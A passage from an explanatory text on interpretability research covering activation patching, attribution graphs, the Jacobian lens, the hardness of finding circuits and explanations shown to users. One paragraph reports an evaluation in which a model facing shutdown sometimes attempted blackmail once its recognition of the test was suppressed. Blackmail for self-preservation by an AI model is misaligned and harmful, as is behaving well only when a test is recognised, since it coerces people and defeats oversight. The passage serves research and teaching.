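Suppose *m* is 4 on the Dallas prompt, −4 on the Oakland prompt and −2 after the patch. The patch has moved *m* by 6 of the 8 points between the two prompts, or 75 per cent. The researcher can repeat this for each layer and token to map where in the network the difference between the two cities affects the answer.

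Such a map is better evidence than a neuron label, because a neuron that is active whenever a text concerns Texas may help to produce "Austin" or may be a by-product that no later layer uses, and its activity could look the same in both cases. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) compares such a by-product to a scoreboard, which tracks a game without affecting it. In one experiment, researchers asked the company's model, Claude, to think of a sport and then name it. They found a pattern for "soccer" in the activations just before the answer and replaced it with an equally strong pattern for "rugby". Claude then answered "rugby", which would not have happened if the pattern were only a by-product.

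Researchers can run a network twice on the same input and change something inside it partway through the second run. Every number before the change is identical in both runs, so any difference in the output must come from the change. A medical trial, by contrast, needs two groups of patients because nobody can both take a drug and not take it.

The meaning of the difference still depends on the replacement value the researcher chooses. Setting an activation to zero may put the network in a state it never reaches in ordinary use, and the network may then fail for reasons unrelated to the missing information. In their test on "is" and "are", Arora and colleagues instead held activations at their average, a method called mean ablation.

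They use it to test a proposed circuit in two ways. Let *m*(circuit) be the score gap when only the circuit works normally and everything else is at its average, *m*(rest) the gap when only everything else works normally, and *m*(none) the gap when the whole network is at its average. Then:

faithfulness = [*m*(circuit) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(none)]

completeness = [*m*(rest) − *m*(none)] / [*m*(model) − *m*(none)]

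A perfect circuit scores 1 on faithfulness because it does the whole task alone. Confusingly, it scores 0 on completeness, because that score measures how much of the task the rest of the network can do without the circuit.

Testing every activation separately would take far too long. A ten-token prompt in Llama 3.1 8B involves about 4.6 million neuron activations, and each patch needs its own run. Researchers therefore estimate the effects with calculus. For a neuron whose activation is *v* on one prompt and *v*′ on the other, the estimated effect is

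(*v* − *v*′) × ∂*m*/∂*v*

where the second factor is the rate at which the score gap changes as the activation changes. One backward pass through the network gives this rate for every neuron. The estimate would be exact only if the output responded in a straight line, which it doesn't, so Arora and colleagues use it to choose the neurons and then test the chosen circuit by ablation in the original model.

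### Drawing the route

Knowing that the vector for "Dallas" matters doesn't explain how the network gets from it to "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) tried to map the whole route from input to output for individual prompts to Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic. They call the resulting diagrams attribution graphs.

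They started by building a more readable substitute for part of the model, called a cross-layer transcoder. Unlike a sparse autoencoder, it takes over the calculation that the feed-forward layers perform. It has 30 million features, few of them active at once. Its results don't quite match the original's, so for each prompt the researchers added correction terms, called error nodes, to make up the difference. They did not replace the attention layers, and they copied the attention patterns, which determine how much each token takes from each earlier one, from the original model's run on the same prompt.

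With those patterns fixed, the researchers could calculate how strongly each active feature contributed to each later one and to the output. They drew the features as nodes and the contributions as links, removed whatever had little effect on the answer, and grouped features with related meanings by hand. For the Dallas prompt, the features for "Dallas" led to a group for "Texas", and the features for "capital" led to a group that promotes the names of capitals. The two routes met in features that promote "Austin". The researchers also found a shortcut that bypassed this two-step reasoning.

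Because this describes only the substitute, the researchers tested it on the original Haiku. They fixed the features' labels and groups beforehand, then suppressed one group at a time. Suppressing "Dallas" weakened "Texas" but left the features that promote capitals largely unaffected, and Haiku named other state capitals. When they suppressed the features that promote capitals, Haiku gave words that weren't capitals. When they suppressed "Texas" and activated the "California" features they had found with the Oakland prompt, Haiku answered "Sacramento", which a memorised sentence about Dallas would not explain.

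Arora and colleagues later repeated the study on an open model, Llama 3.1 8B, using ordinary neurons instead of a transcoder. They found small sets of neurons that mapped a city to its state, and could change the model's answer by adjusting them. Two teams found much the same steps using different models and different units, so the steps are less likely to be an artifact of the transcoder.

### How the model adds 36 and 59

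Addition is a useful test because people know several ways to do it. A schoolchild adds the ones digits, say 6 and 9, writes down 5, carries the 1 and then adds the tens. Haiku could have learned this method or memorised the answers.

Lindsey and colleagues found that Haiku completes "36+59=" using two groups of features at the same time. One group estimates the sum at around 92, while the other handles the final digits. The second group includes features that behave like entries in a look-up table. One of these is active when a number ending in 6 is added to a number ending in 9, and it promotes answers ending in 5. Later features combine the two results into 95.

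This works because any ten consecutive whole numbers include exactly one that ends in 5. If the rough route narrows the sum to between 88 and 97, the last digit identifies it as 95. The rough route can be off by several units without causing a mistake, the last-digit route doesn't need the tens digit, and nothing in the graph corresponds to carrying the 1.

Haiku has therefore memorised small facts about digits, and it combines them using a procedure that works for sums it has not memorised.

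The graphs also showed that Haiku can consider possible rhymes before it starts a line of poetry, rather than only at the end of the line, as people often guess because language models produce one token at a time. Given a line ending in "grab it", Haiku completed the couplet with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break. Changing those features at the line break altered the last word, while the same change at other tokens had no effect.

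### What the graphs leave out

Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, which is more than anybody could have managed a few years earlier. The published cases are successes, so they are biased towards computations that the method handles well. The researchers accept that even these cases capture only a small part of what the model does.

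Error nodes are one of the gaps. Researchers can measure how much an error node contributes to an answer, but they cannot label it because it is whatever the transcoder failed to reproduce. If much of an answer passes through error nodes, the contributions in the graph still add up correctly, but a step in the middle is unexplained.

Because the attention patterns are fixed, an attribution graph also doesn't explain how the model chose which parts of the prompt to use. Suppose a prompt mentions both Dallas and Oakland and asks which state the first city is in. To answer, the model has to take information from "Dallas" and ignore "Oakland". The graph can include a link from "Dallas" to "Texas", but it doesn't show how attention selected the right city, which may be the hardest part of the question.

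### The Jacobian lens

In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to read the intermediate steps with less computation. They call it the Jacobian lens in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. A Jacobian is a table of rates of change. Here it records how much a slight change to each number in an earlier layer's vector would change each number in the model's final vectors.

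On a single prompt, these rates mix up what an activation generally means with what it happens to lead to there. The blog Astral Codex Ten gives the example of a British speaker discussing the Napoleonic Wars. An activation for "enemy" would make "France" more likely later on, although enemies have no general connection with France. Gurnee and colleagues therefore average over a thousand passages and over all pairs of an earlier token *t* and the same or a later token *t*′:

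*J*ₗ = average of ∂*h*(final, *t*′) / ∂*h*(*l*, *t*)

Here *h*(*l*, *t*) is the vector for token *t* at layer *l*. To read a vector, researchers multiply it by *J*ₗ and pass the result through the model's last step, which produces the token scores. The highest-scoring tokens are those that the vector would, on average, make the model more likely to produce now or later. The same calculation assigns each token in the vocabulary a direction at each layer, so researchers can use the lens to change vectors as well as read them.

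Older methods of this kind have weaknesses. The logit lens applies the model's last step to earlier layers without any correction, and often produces fragments of words. The tuned lens adds a correction trained to match the final output, so it tends to show the answer instead of the intermediate steps.

When Claude Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the Jacobian lens showed 21, then 42, then 49 at successively later layers. This sequence matches the steps of the calculation, but it doesn't by itself establish that the model used 21 and 42 to reach 49.

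### France and the Eiffel Tower

Astral Codex Ten explains the key experiment with the question "What is the currency of the country that contains the Eiffel Tower?" To reach the answer, the euro, by reasoning, a model has to identify France, a word that appears in neither the question nor the answer.

In the middle layers, the researcher looks for "France" among the top words in the lens. If it is there, the researcher takes the lens directions for "France" and "China", measures how much of each the activation vector contains, and swaps the two amounts. Suppose, for simplicity, that the directions are perpendicular and the vector contains 3 units of "France", 0.2 of "China" and other material. After the swap, it contains 0.2 of "France" and 3 of "China", and the other material is unchanged. The researcher does this at every token across a band of layers and lets the rest of the network run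 as usual, and the model now answers "yuan".

The prompt still contains the words "Eiffel Tower", and the parameters are unchanged. The later layers derived the currency from the country in the altered activations, so "France" was an intermediate step in the original calculation.

The swap might have changed the answer directly, because the "France" direction might already contain a little "euro" and the "China" direction a little "yuan". Gurnee and colleagues checked this by comparing swaps of the intermediate step with swaps of the answer itself. If the intermediate swap worked by carrying the answer with it, both should take effect at the same depth. The intermediate swap took effect about 17 per cent earlier, which is consistent with the network computing the country before the currency.

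They also measured how often such swaps work. On 50 factual questions with one unspoken step, swapping that step made the expected new answer the model's top-ranked one 54 per cent of the time in Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70 per cent of the time in both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. These are good results, since the targets were random members of the same category, but the method still did not control the answer on a fair number of questions.

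Another experiment tested whether one representation can serve several purposes. The prompts asked for France's capital, language or continent, and the same swap to "China" changed all three answers correctly. Anthropic's summary also lists the currency, which became the yuan. If the model kept a separate copy of the country for each kind of question, one edit should not have worked for all of them.

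The swap worked best with countries, however. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, it worked in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled its strength. At normal strength, it worked in 42 of the 48 trials with countries and in none of the 48 with number words. Gurnee and colleagues can't yet tell whether the model handles small numbers in some other way or the lens has the wrong directions for them.

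### A workspace for some tasks

The term "workspace" comes from global workspace theory in neuroscience, which holds that information becomes consciously accessible when the brain makes it available to many specialised processes at once. Gurnee and colleagues argue that the patterns they find with the lens, which they call the J-space, play a similar role in Claude. They take no position on whether the model has experiences.

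Their best evidence is that only some tasks depend on these patterns. They showed Claude Sonnet 4.5 a passage in Spanish, replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its activations, and gave it several tasks that require knowing the passage's language.

| Task | Answer before the swap | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
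| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Continue the passage | Fluent Spanish | Fluent Spanish |
| Say whether the passage changes language partway (a French sentence had been added) | Yes | Yes |

The model evidently represents the passage's language as Spanish in more than one form, and it can use one form to keep writing Spanish after researchers have overwritten the other. *J-Space*, an explainer from the AI platform Hugging Face, interprets the result the same way. It also reproduces a small example of the lens on an open model, which is useful because outsiders can't inspect Claude's activations.

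A similar experiment used text with lines of fixed width. When the researchers asked how many characters a line contained, Sonnet answered 46, and swapping the forties for the sixties changed the answer to 65. When Sonnet continued the text instead, it broke the lines in the right place. The swap had no effect on this task, and no numbers appeared in the lens. The model was using a count that the lens could not detect, so an empty readout is poor evidence that information is absent.

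The team then removed the ten strongest lens directions at every token across a band of layers. At the heaviest setting, accuracy on questions that required an unstated intermediate step fell almost to zero. Sonnet could still judge the sentiment of a text and answer multiple-choice questions about as well as before. Accuracy on school mathematics fell much less when the model wrote out its working than when it answered directly, presumably because the written working contained the intermediate results.

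The same technique helped explain why Sonnet 4.5 behaved well in a test where it acted as an email assistant and discovered that the executive about to shut it down was having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail in 180 runs. The lens showed "fake" and "fictional" while the model was still reading the emails. When researchers removed the directions for these words and related ones, it attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs. It still declined in the other 167, so recognising the test was only part of the reason for its restraint, though a tester who read only the replies would not have known it was a reason.

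The lens also has limits. It has one direction for each token, so "blackmail" may appear only as "black". A readout of "spider", "legs" and "eight" does not show how the model relates those concepts. Readouts from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, which Anthropic requested from an outside reader, warns that the J-space is at best an approximation to the space in which the model does its thinking. Gurnee and colleagues also do not know what causes a concept to enter the J-space. Researchers can follow information once the model has selected it but know far less about how the selection happens, which is much the same gap that fixed attention patterns leave.

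### Where tracing breaks down

A part of a network can matter even if removing it changes nothing, because networks often have spares. Suppose two routes, A and B, can each produce a score gap of 4 for "Austin", and a later layer limits the total to 4. Removing either route leaves the gap at 4, so a researcher who tests them one at a time will conclude that neither matters, although removing both brings the gap to 0. Arora and colleagues use two measures that would catch this problem. Route A alone has a faithfulness of 1, which looks perfect, but its completeness is also 1 when it should be 0.

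Wang and colleagues traced how the small model GPT-2 predicts which of two people a sentence will name next. When they disabled the attention components that copy the name into the answer, other components that had contributed little until then took over. The shortcut in the Dallas graph may provide a similar backup.

Compensation can also make a part look more important than it is. Only 10 to 15 per cent of the variation in a typical representation of an unspoken step lies along the lens directions. Gurnee and colleagues swapped only the remainder, and the answer still changed on 28 per cent of prompts, which suggested that the remainder affected the answer directly. When they repeated the swap while holding the relevant lens directions at their original values, the figure fell to 6 per cent. In the first swap, later layers had apparently used the altered remainder to rebuild the concept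 along the lens directions.

Another difficulty is that a substitute model's transcoders can reproduce a layer's output without calculating it the same way, so the graph may contain indirect links that don't exist in the original. Testing on the original model only partly solves this. When Lindsey and colleagues change a feature, they hold the activations up to a chosen layer at fixed values, so effects before that layer must agree with the graph and only later effects can contradict it. They therefore put most weight on whether the model's final answer changes as predicted, and the Dallas graph did well by that standard.

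A good account of one prompt may also not hold for another. The error nodes and attention patterns differ for each prompt, so every attribution graph describes a slightly different substitute for the network. In the Dallas experiment, replacing Texas with something other than an American state sometimes required a much stronger intervention, perhaps because the replacement's features fitted less naturally into the same circuit. Lindsey and colleagues found planned rhymes in only about half the poems they examined. Either Haiku doesn't always plan, or the transcoder lacks features for some of the words, and the graphs don't show which.

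An attribution graph explains one token, so a 300-token reply needs 300 graphs, and someone has to label and group the features in each. Each graph also treats the preceding text as given. If the model makes a mistake in its tenth token, that mistake is part of the input for the eleventh, so the explanation for every later token lies partly in an earlier graph. This is much harder with reasoning models, which may write thousands of tokens before they answer. Automated labelling would reduce the work, but someone would still have to combine thousands of graphs into one explanation that a person could follow.

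### What researchers can now explain

Researchers can now give tested explanations of some short computations in particular contexts. They know roughly how Haiku gets from Dallas to Austin, how it adds 36 and 59, and where it chooses a rhyme. They can sometimes predict what a model will answer after they change one of its intermediate steps. This is a demanding test, and neuron labels alone would not be enough to make such predictions. None of this explains a whole model. Barez and colleagues warn that what they call the "interpretability gap", the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, may widen as models grow.

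Tracing is less advanced for feed rankers. Activation patching should work on them, since it requires only a network and an output to measure. The Jacobian lens is harder to apply because it describes activations by the words they make more likely, and a ranker produces probabilities of likes and replies rather than words.

To study the chatbot that gave Sydney as the capital of Australia, a researcher could look for the representation of "Australia" in the middle layers, replace it with that of "Canada", and see what the chatbot answers. "Toronto" would suggest that the model tends to name a country's largest city. "Ottawa" would suggest that its procedure for finding capitals works and that the error is in what it has stored about Australia. An engineer might be able to use either finding, but it would cover only one kind of mistake in one version of one model, and a different circuit might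 pass the same test.

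## Whether an explanation can be unique, computable and understandable

It is easy to build a network in which two different circuits pass the same test. The exclusive-or function, or XOR, gives 1 when exactly one of its two inputs, *a* and *b*, is 1. It can be computed as "*a* or *b*, but not both" or as "*a* without *b*, or *b* without *a*". The network below has four hidden neurons, each of which outputs 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise. The network outputs 1 if the total *h*₁ − *h*₂ + *h*₃ + *h*₄ is above 0.5.

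| *a*, *b* | *h*₁: *a* or *b* | *h*₂: *a* and *b* | *h*₃: *a* without *b* | *h*₄: *b* without *a* | Total | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A researcher who switches off *h*₃ and *h*₄ is left with *h*₁ − *h*₂, which equals 0, 1, 1 and 0 on the four inputs. Every answer is still right, so the researcher reports that the network uses "*a* or *b*, but not both". A colleague who switches off *h*₁ and *h*₂ gets the same four totals from *h*₃ + *h*₄ and reports the other recipe. Of the 16 possible sets of hidden neurons, six give the right answer on every input. Choosing the smallest set doesn't leave a single explanation, because both researchers' circuits have two neurons and no single neuron is enough.

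Even if both researchers settle on *h*₁ and *h*₂, they may disagree about what those neurons do. One may read them as logic, an "or" with an exception. The other may read them as counting the inputs that are on. In that reading, *h*₁ is active if at least one input is on, *h*₂ is active if at least two are, and the difference shows whether exactly one is on.

In 2025, Maxime Méloux and colleagues tested whether explanations were unique in small networks trained on logic functions. The networks were small enough to list every candidate explanation, whereas researchers normally stop at one that works. They tried two strategies, and neither gave a unique result. When they found a circuit first and then interpreted it, several circuits reproduced the same behaviour, and a single circuit had several interpretations. When they started from a candidate algorithm and searched the network for activations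 that behave like its variables, several algorithms matched the same network, and one algorithm could match different parts of it.

More than one explanation of the same behaviour can meet the field's usual criteria. This is established for small networks. How much it affects language models is unknown, because nobody could list every candidate explanation.

### When a second explanation matters

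Méloux and colleagues accept that an explanation may not need to be unique. An engineer who only wants to predict or change a network's answers can use any explanation that makes this possible.

Both recipes predict all four answers of the XOR network, but they do badly at predicting what happens when a hidden unit is switched off. The recipe "*a* or *b*, but not both" predicts that switching off *h*₁ will make the answer wrong whenever exactly one input is on, but the answer stays correct because *h*₃ and *h*₄ still supply it. The other recipe wrongly predicts damage from switching off *h*₃. An account in which the network runs the two recipes side by side gets both experiments right, and the completeness score used in circuit research would have revealed that both were running. Some of the ambiguity therefore came from accepting a partial account, and stricter tests remove that part.

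No test on this network can distinguish the logic interpretation from the counting interpretation, because the two agree on everything a two-input network can do. It is hard to see what would make either one wrong, or what anyone would lose by choosing one over the other.

A more serious problem is that explanations can agree on every input anyone has tried but differ on untested ones. Someone who wants to predict how a chatbot will behave in a new situation has no evidence for choosing between them.

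Results from larger models are somewhat encouraging, since two teams using different units traced much the same steps from "Dallas" to "Austin". Explanations may agree on the main steps but disagree about which parts of the model carry them out, and the main steps are enough for many purposes.

### The cost of the smallest circuit

A researcher might hope to cut down the candidates by always looking for the shortest explanation. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025), in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*, turned this aim and several like it into exact problems about multilayer perceptrons, networks that consist only of feed-forward layers. In one version the researcher has a network *M*, a single input *x* and a whole number *u*, and has to

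find a set *C* of at most *u* neurons such that *C*(*x*) = *M*(*x*), or report that there is none.

Here *C*(*x*) is the output when every neuron outside *C* is set to zero. To find the smallest circuit, the researcher would look for the lowest *u* that has a solution.

One could test every set of neurons. A network of 100 neurons has about 19 trillion sets of up to ten, and a computer that tested a million a second would need about seven months. With 200 neurons and sets of up to 20, it would need about 57 trillion years. The number of sets does not by itself prove that there is no faster method. A list of 100 names has far more possible orders than either network has sets, yet any computer can sort it in an instant because it doesn't have to try every order.

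Adolfi and colleagues proved that the search for circuits is NP-complete. NP is the class of problems whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, meaning in a time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A quick method that always solved an NP-complete problem would give quick methods for every problem in NP. Nearly all computer scientists believe that no such method exists, but this conjecture, known as P ≠ NP, remains unproved. The conclusion that the search for circuits is infeasible depends on it.

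Finding an approximate answer is also hard in general. Under the same kind of assumption, no quick method can guarantee a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest, or one whose size is arbitrarily close to the smallest in percentage terms. The problem stays hard even for networks with few layers.

| Task (for one input unless stated) | Difficulty |
|---|---|
| Find at most *u* neurons that preserve the output by themselves | NP-complete |
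| Do the same for every possible input | Σ₂ᵖ-complete, probably harder still |
| Find at most *u* neurons whose removal changes the output | NP-complete |
| Confirm that removing any *k* or fewer neurons from a given group changes nothing | coNP-complete, but feasible for small groups |
| Find a working circuit of any size, and one neuron it cannot lose | Quick |
| Find neurons that are active on one set of inputs and inactive on another | Quick |

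The problem is harder for all inputs than for one because even a correct guess is hard to confirm. A researcher can check a proposed circuit on one input by running it once, but checking it on every input may take an astronomical number of runs. (That the all-inputs version is strictly harder is another conjecture, and a stronger one than P ≠ NP.) Adolfi and colleagues think this partly explains interpretability illusions, in which a circuit matches the model on a test set and then fails elsewhere.

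Checking for backup components is more manageable than the table may suggest. A researcher who suspects that 20 particular neurons back one another up has about a million subsets to remove and test, regardless of the size of the rest of the network.

Finding neurons by when they are active is also quick. Researchers do roughly this when they label neurons, but the quick tasks tend to explain less.

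### An easier circuit to find

One of the quick tasks is close to what researchers already do. The researcher puts the neurons in any order and removes them one at a time. The output is right at the start and presumably wrong once every neuron is gone, so at some point removing a neuron makes it wrong. The neurons present just before that removal form a working circuit, and the researcher knows that the circuit needs the neuron removed next.

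The researcher can remove the first half of the list at once instead of one item at a time, check whether the output is still right, and continue in whichever part must contain a change. For a list of all the neurons in Llama 3.1 8B, this takes about 19 tests.

Adolfi and colleagues call the result quasi-minimal. It may contain hundreds of thousands of neurons that contribute nothing, which is why it takes so little computation to find. A widely used program for automated circuit discovery removes components one by one and restores any whose removal does more than a little damage. Since the program runs quickly, it is unlikely to be solving the hard problem, and Adolfi and colleagues argue that it finds something like quasi-minimal circuits. This would explain complaints that its circuits contain superfluous parts, fail on new inputs and vary with the settings.

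### What the disproof of the exponential time hypothesis changed

Many hardness results in computer science depend on the exponential time hypothesis, a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP, which turned out to be false in October 2026. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed it in 1999. It concerns 3-SAT, the problem of setting *n* true-or-false variables to satisfy a list of conditions with three terms each. According to the hypothesis, any method's worst-case running time grows at least as fast as 2^(δ*n*), for some fixed δ > 0. On 26 October, OpenAI and Anthropic each announced that one of their models had disproved it, according to AFP's *Shock, vindication, regret* (2026).

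This does not change the NP-completeness results. A method for 3-SAT that took 2^(*n*/log *n*) steps would refute the hypothesis, but with a million variables, and logarithms to base 2, it would still need about 2^50,000 steps, far too many to run. The result does not establish that P equals NP (Popular AI, 2026, *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?*), and it has no near-term practical use. Voss (2026), in *AI Models Independently Refute 27-Year-Old ETH Conjecture*, reports that Anthropic's algorithm is faster than brute force only above 10^10,000 variables, and no network has anywhere near that many neurons.

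Adolfi and colleagues state their theorems without the exponential time hypothesis, but their results about shallow networks rely on an assumption that the hypothesis implied. The assumption is that problems hard for a class named W[1] have no method whose running time grows explosively only with the small quantity, such as the number of layers. The disproof of the hypothesis doesn't refute this assumption, but computer scientists now have to defend it without that support.

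### Hard in the worst case

All of these theorems concern the worst case. They rule out a quick method that works on every possible network, but the proofs use networks constructed to be difficult, and trained networks might be much easier. 3-SAT is NP-complete, yet programs for satisfiability problems do reasonably well on many practical examples. Adolfi and colleagues show how to translate the one-input circuit problem into a satisfiability problem, so researchers could try those programs on it.

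Adolfi and colleagues are not optimistic that trained networks have a helpful structure, and say that the evidence so far is against it. The 200 or so neurons that Arora and colleagues found for choosing between "is" and "are" suggest a less pessimistic view. Nobody knows whether 150 would have been enough, but an explanation with 50 unnecessary neurons is still useful. The theorems also mostly concern an exact match with the network's output, whereas researchers usually accept a score gap close to the original. Adolfi and colleagues suggest studying approximate outputs in further work.

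For a single prompt, the complexity results are more a reason not to expect guarantees than an obstacle to progress. They are a bigger problem for anyone who wants an explanation that holds on every input, because good results on a test set give little assurance about other inputs. The results also apply to chatbots to some extent, because language models contain feed-forward layers too.

### Concepts that people lack

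Researchers might find a small circuit that passes every test and still be unable to understand it, because its parts might stand for things for which people have no concept. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) raised the worry that people will have trouble understanding even a faithful explanation of a strong network's decisions if its representations don't resemble human concepts.

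AlphaZero, a program from Google DeepMind, is a good place to look for such concepts because it learned chess by playing against itself, without human games to imitate, and became far stronger than any person. McGrath and colleagues, who included the former world champion Vladimir Kramnik, still found a broad range of human chess concepts in its network. Some of what people know about chess evidently comes from the game itself, so a program can learn it without studying human play.

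Human concepts and a network's own may overlap less in the network's deeper layers. In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) studied a different chess network, which has 270 million parameters and plays at grandmaster strength. They could detect ideas such as control of the centre with up to 85 per cent accuracy in its early layers, but only 50 to 65 per cent in the deeper ones. They describe the deeper representations as alien. However, the lower accuracy does not show that the deeper layers contain inhuman concepts, because those layers may drop "control of the centre" once earlier layers have used it.

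### Teaching AlphaZero's concepts to grandmasters

Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap through Concept Discovery and Transfer in AlphaZero*, searched AlphaZero for concepts that humans don't have, then tried to teach them to people. To find a candidate concept, they compared the line of play AlphaZero selected in a position with a worse line from its search. They then looked for a direction in the network's activations that separated the two lines, using as few activations as possible.

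Most directions found this way are useless to a player, so the team kept only those that were new and teachable. A direction counted as new if it was easier to build from the activations in AlphaZero's own games than from those in human games. It counted as teachable if a weaker version of AlphaZero, after training on positions that exemplified the concept, chose the stronger version's moves more often in other positions of the same kind.

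In the human study, four top grandmasters first solved puzzles built from the example positions. They then saw AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those puzzles, with no explanation in words, and finally solved new puzzles that drew on the same concepts. All four did better in the last stage than in the first, by 6 to 42 percentage points. Each player had only about a dozen puzzles per stage, so the smallest gain amounts to about one more puzzle solved.

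Because the positions were new, the players were probably not just remembering answers. But they may have learned something vaguer than the concept, such as that AlphaZero tends to play quiet moves where a person would attack. According to Newsroom America's *MIT Technology Review Explores Whether Humans Can Understand What AI Learns* (2026), a digest of a book excerpt by the reporter Grace Huckins, the players' comments suggested some explicit grasp of the ideas, but it is hard to judge how complete that grasp was.

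Schut and colleagues discarded the concepts that a weaker network could not learn from examples, and these may be the ones that people would find hardest. The experiment refutes the claim that people can never learn what a superhuman system has discovered, but because of this filter it does not show how much of AlphaZero's knowledge people could learn. The claim that they will never be able to learn some of it is still a conjecture.

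### Krenn's worry about physics

According to Newsroom America, Mario Krenn of the University of Tübingen, who researches AI in physics, expects computers to produce solutions fairly soon that physicists can no longer understand. He calls this the "dystopia of future science", because to him the whole goal of physics is to understand things from first principles. But he thinks new tools, perhaps AI systems themselves, could break such solutions into manageable pieces.

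Been Kim of Google DeepMind, one of the researchers behind the AlphaZero study, hopes to teach people some of what networks have learned. Her approach borrows the "zone of proximal development" from education research, where it means what a learner can do with help but not yet alone. Newsroom America notes that science has no obvious equivalent of chess puzzles. Scientists would also be unhappy with a method they could use but not explain to their colleagues, whereas a grandmaster benefits just from finding the right move.

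In mathematics, a reader can know that a theorem is true without following its proof. For example, OpenAI published its disproof of the exponential time hypothesis with a version in Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step. People still have to check that the formal statement means what they think it means, but that is much less work than following the proof. Neural networks cannot currently be checked this way, since there is usually no formal statement of what a chatbot should do.

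### How complete an explanation has to be

The philosopher Rémy Demichelis is more pessimistic than Krenn. In *What Is It That You Don't Understand?* (2024), he argues that complete transparency is a vain hope and that people will only ever have partial interpretations. One of his arguments comes from W. V. O. Quine, who imagined a linguist hearing a speaker of an unknown language say "gavagai" while pointing at a rabbit. The word might mean the rabbit, its ears or an animal in that position. Similarly, an image classifier trained only on photographs of wolves in snow may have learned to label the snow "wolf".

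The comparison fits the classifier better than the people who study it, because they can show the classifier a picture of a wolf on grass, or of snow with no wolf, and rule out one reading or the other. Some ambiguity will remain, as it did between logic and counting, but much less than the linguist faced on the first day.

Demichelis's other argument, which is harder to answer, draws on a Jorge Luis Borges story in which mapmakers produce a map as large as the empire it depicts, and later generations find it useless. A chatbot's parameters and code are like that map because they describe the system in full but are too detailed for people to use as an explanation. A usable explanation has to leave things out, and what it can leave out depends on what people want it for.

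None of these limits affects a product manager who only counts how often a chatbot calls Sydney the capital of Australia. An engineer who wants to correct the mistake needs a circuit that responds to changes as predicted, but can accept that another circuit would have worked equally well, or that a few hundred neurons are unnecessary. An auditor who has to certify that the chatbot will never give dangerous advice needs an explanation that holds for every prompt and that somebody can understand, and would face all three limits at once.

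## Explanations shown to users and whether they are true

Most users see explanations in the form of highlighted words, a notice under a post, a reason that a chatbot writes on request, or the text that a reasoning model produces before its answer, rather than circuits or neuron labels. Anyone who asks a chatbot why it called Sydney the capital of Australia will get a fluent reply. That reply is faithful if it accurately describes the process that produced the answer, and merely plausible if it only sounds right. Users can judge whether the reply is plausible, but they usually can't check whether it is faithful.

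### Highlighted words

Input attribution gives each part of an input a number for its contribution to the output, and a display turns the numbers into colours. Suppose a classifier gives positive scores to praise and negative scores to criticism, and scores a two-word review and its fragments as follows:

| Text | Score |
|---|---|
| (empty) | 0 |
| good | 2 |
| not | −1 |
| not good | −2 |

The simplest method deletes one word at a time. Deleting "not" raises the score from −2 to 2, so "not" contributed −4. Deleting "good" raises it from −2 to −1, so "good" contributed −1. The display would therefore mark both words as negative.

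A popular method called SHAP instead averages a word's effect over every order in which the words could be added. "Good" adds 2 if it comes first and −1 if it comes after "not", for an average of 0.5. "Not" adds −1 if it comes first and −4 if it comes after "good", for an average of −2.5. These contributions add up to the actual score of −2, but "good" now counts as positive. Both calculations are correct, but a user who sees the word in red or green can't tell which one was used.

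Kancharla (2026), in *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models*, compared three methods of explaining a small sentiment classifier's predictions. Integrated gradients adds up the model's sensitivity to each word as the input moves from a blank baseline to the real text. It gave stable results and picked out words like "wonderful". SHAP's results varied with its settings. Attention rollout, which combines attention across layers, often highlighted punctuation and a marker at the start of the text. Kancharla preferred integrated gradients, but judged faithfulness by whether the highlighted words plausibly influenced the prediction. If the classifier had in fact relied on punctuation, the method that revealed this would have looked like the worst of the three.

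In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues proposed a sanity check that does not depend on intuition. They replaced a trained image network's parameters with random ones and checked whether the highlighted regions changed. Plain gradients passed, but the highlights from some methods, such as guided backpropagation, stayed much the same. A picture that traces the outline of a bird looks convincing even if the network has learned nothing about birds. Gal Yona and Daniel Greenfeld argued in 2021 that some of these failures came from the choice of tasks, so the check may have been too harsh on particular methods. Even passing it shows only that the highlights depend on the network in some way. Pafla, Larson and colleagues (2026), in *Embodied Explainability and Ontological Obstacles*, cite other evidence that highlights can shift after changes to the input that make no practical difference.

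### "Why am I seeing this?"

Feeds often show a short notice explaining why a post appeared, such as "because you follow this account". The notice may correctly explain how the post became a candidate. But if all the candidates came from accounts the user follows, the notice would be true of all of them and would not explain why this post came first. It might have come first because the system predicted a 2 per cent chance that the user would reply and multiplied that figure by 10 when scoring the post.

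Galasso (2026), in *Communicative Transparency by Design*, is concerned more with whom such notices address and what people can do in response than with whether the notices are accurate. One example is a notice that takes two steps to reach, uses technical English and offers no way to give feedback. Galasso also describes a 2025 experiment on short-video platforms by Moon, Kim and Jung. Explanations and user controls made people who already understood algorithms see the platform as more transparent and legitimate, but people with little such knowledge did not benefit. In an earlier survey of Norwegians, 40 per cent reported no awareness that algorithms select what they see.

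These are good reasons to write clearer notices. However, the experiment measured how transparent a platform seemed, and a clear but false notice could also make a platform seem transparent.

### Planting a hint

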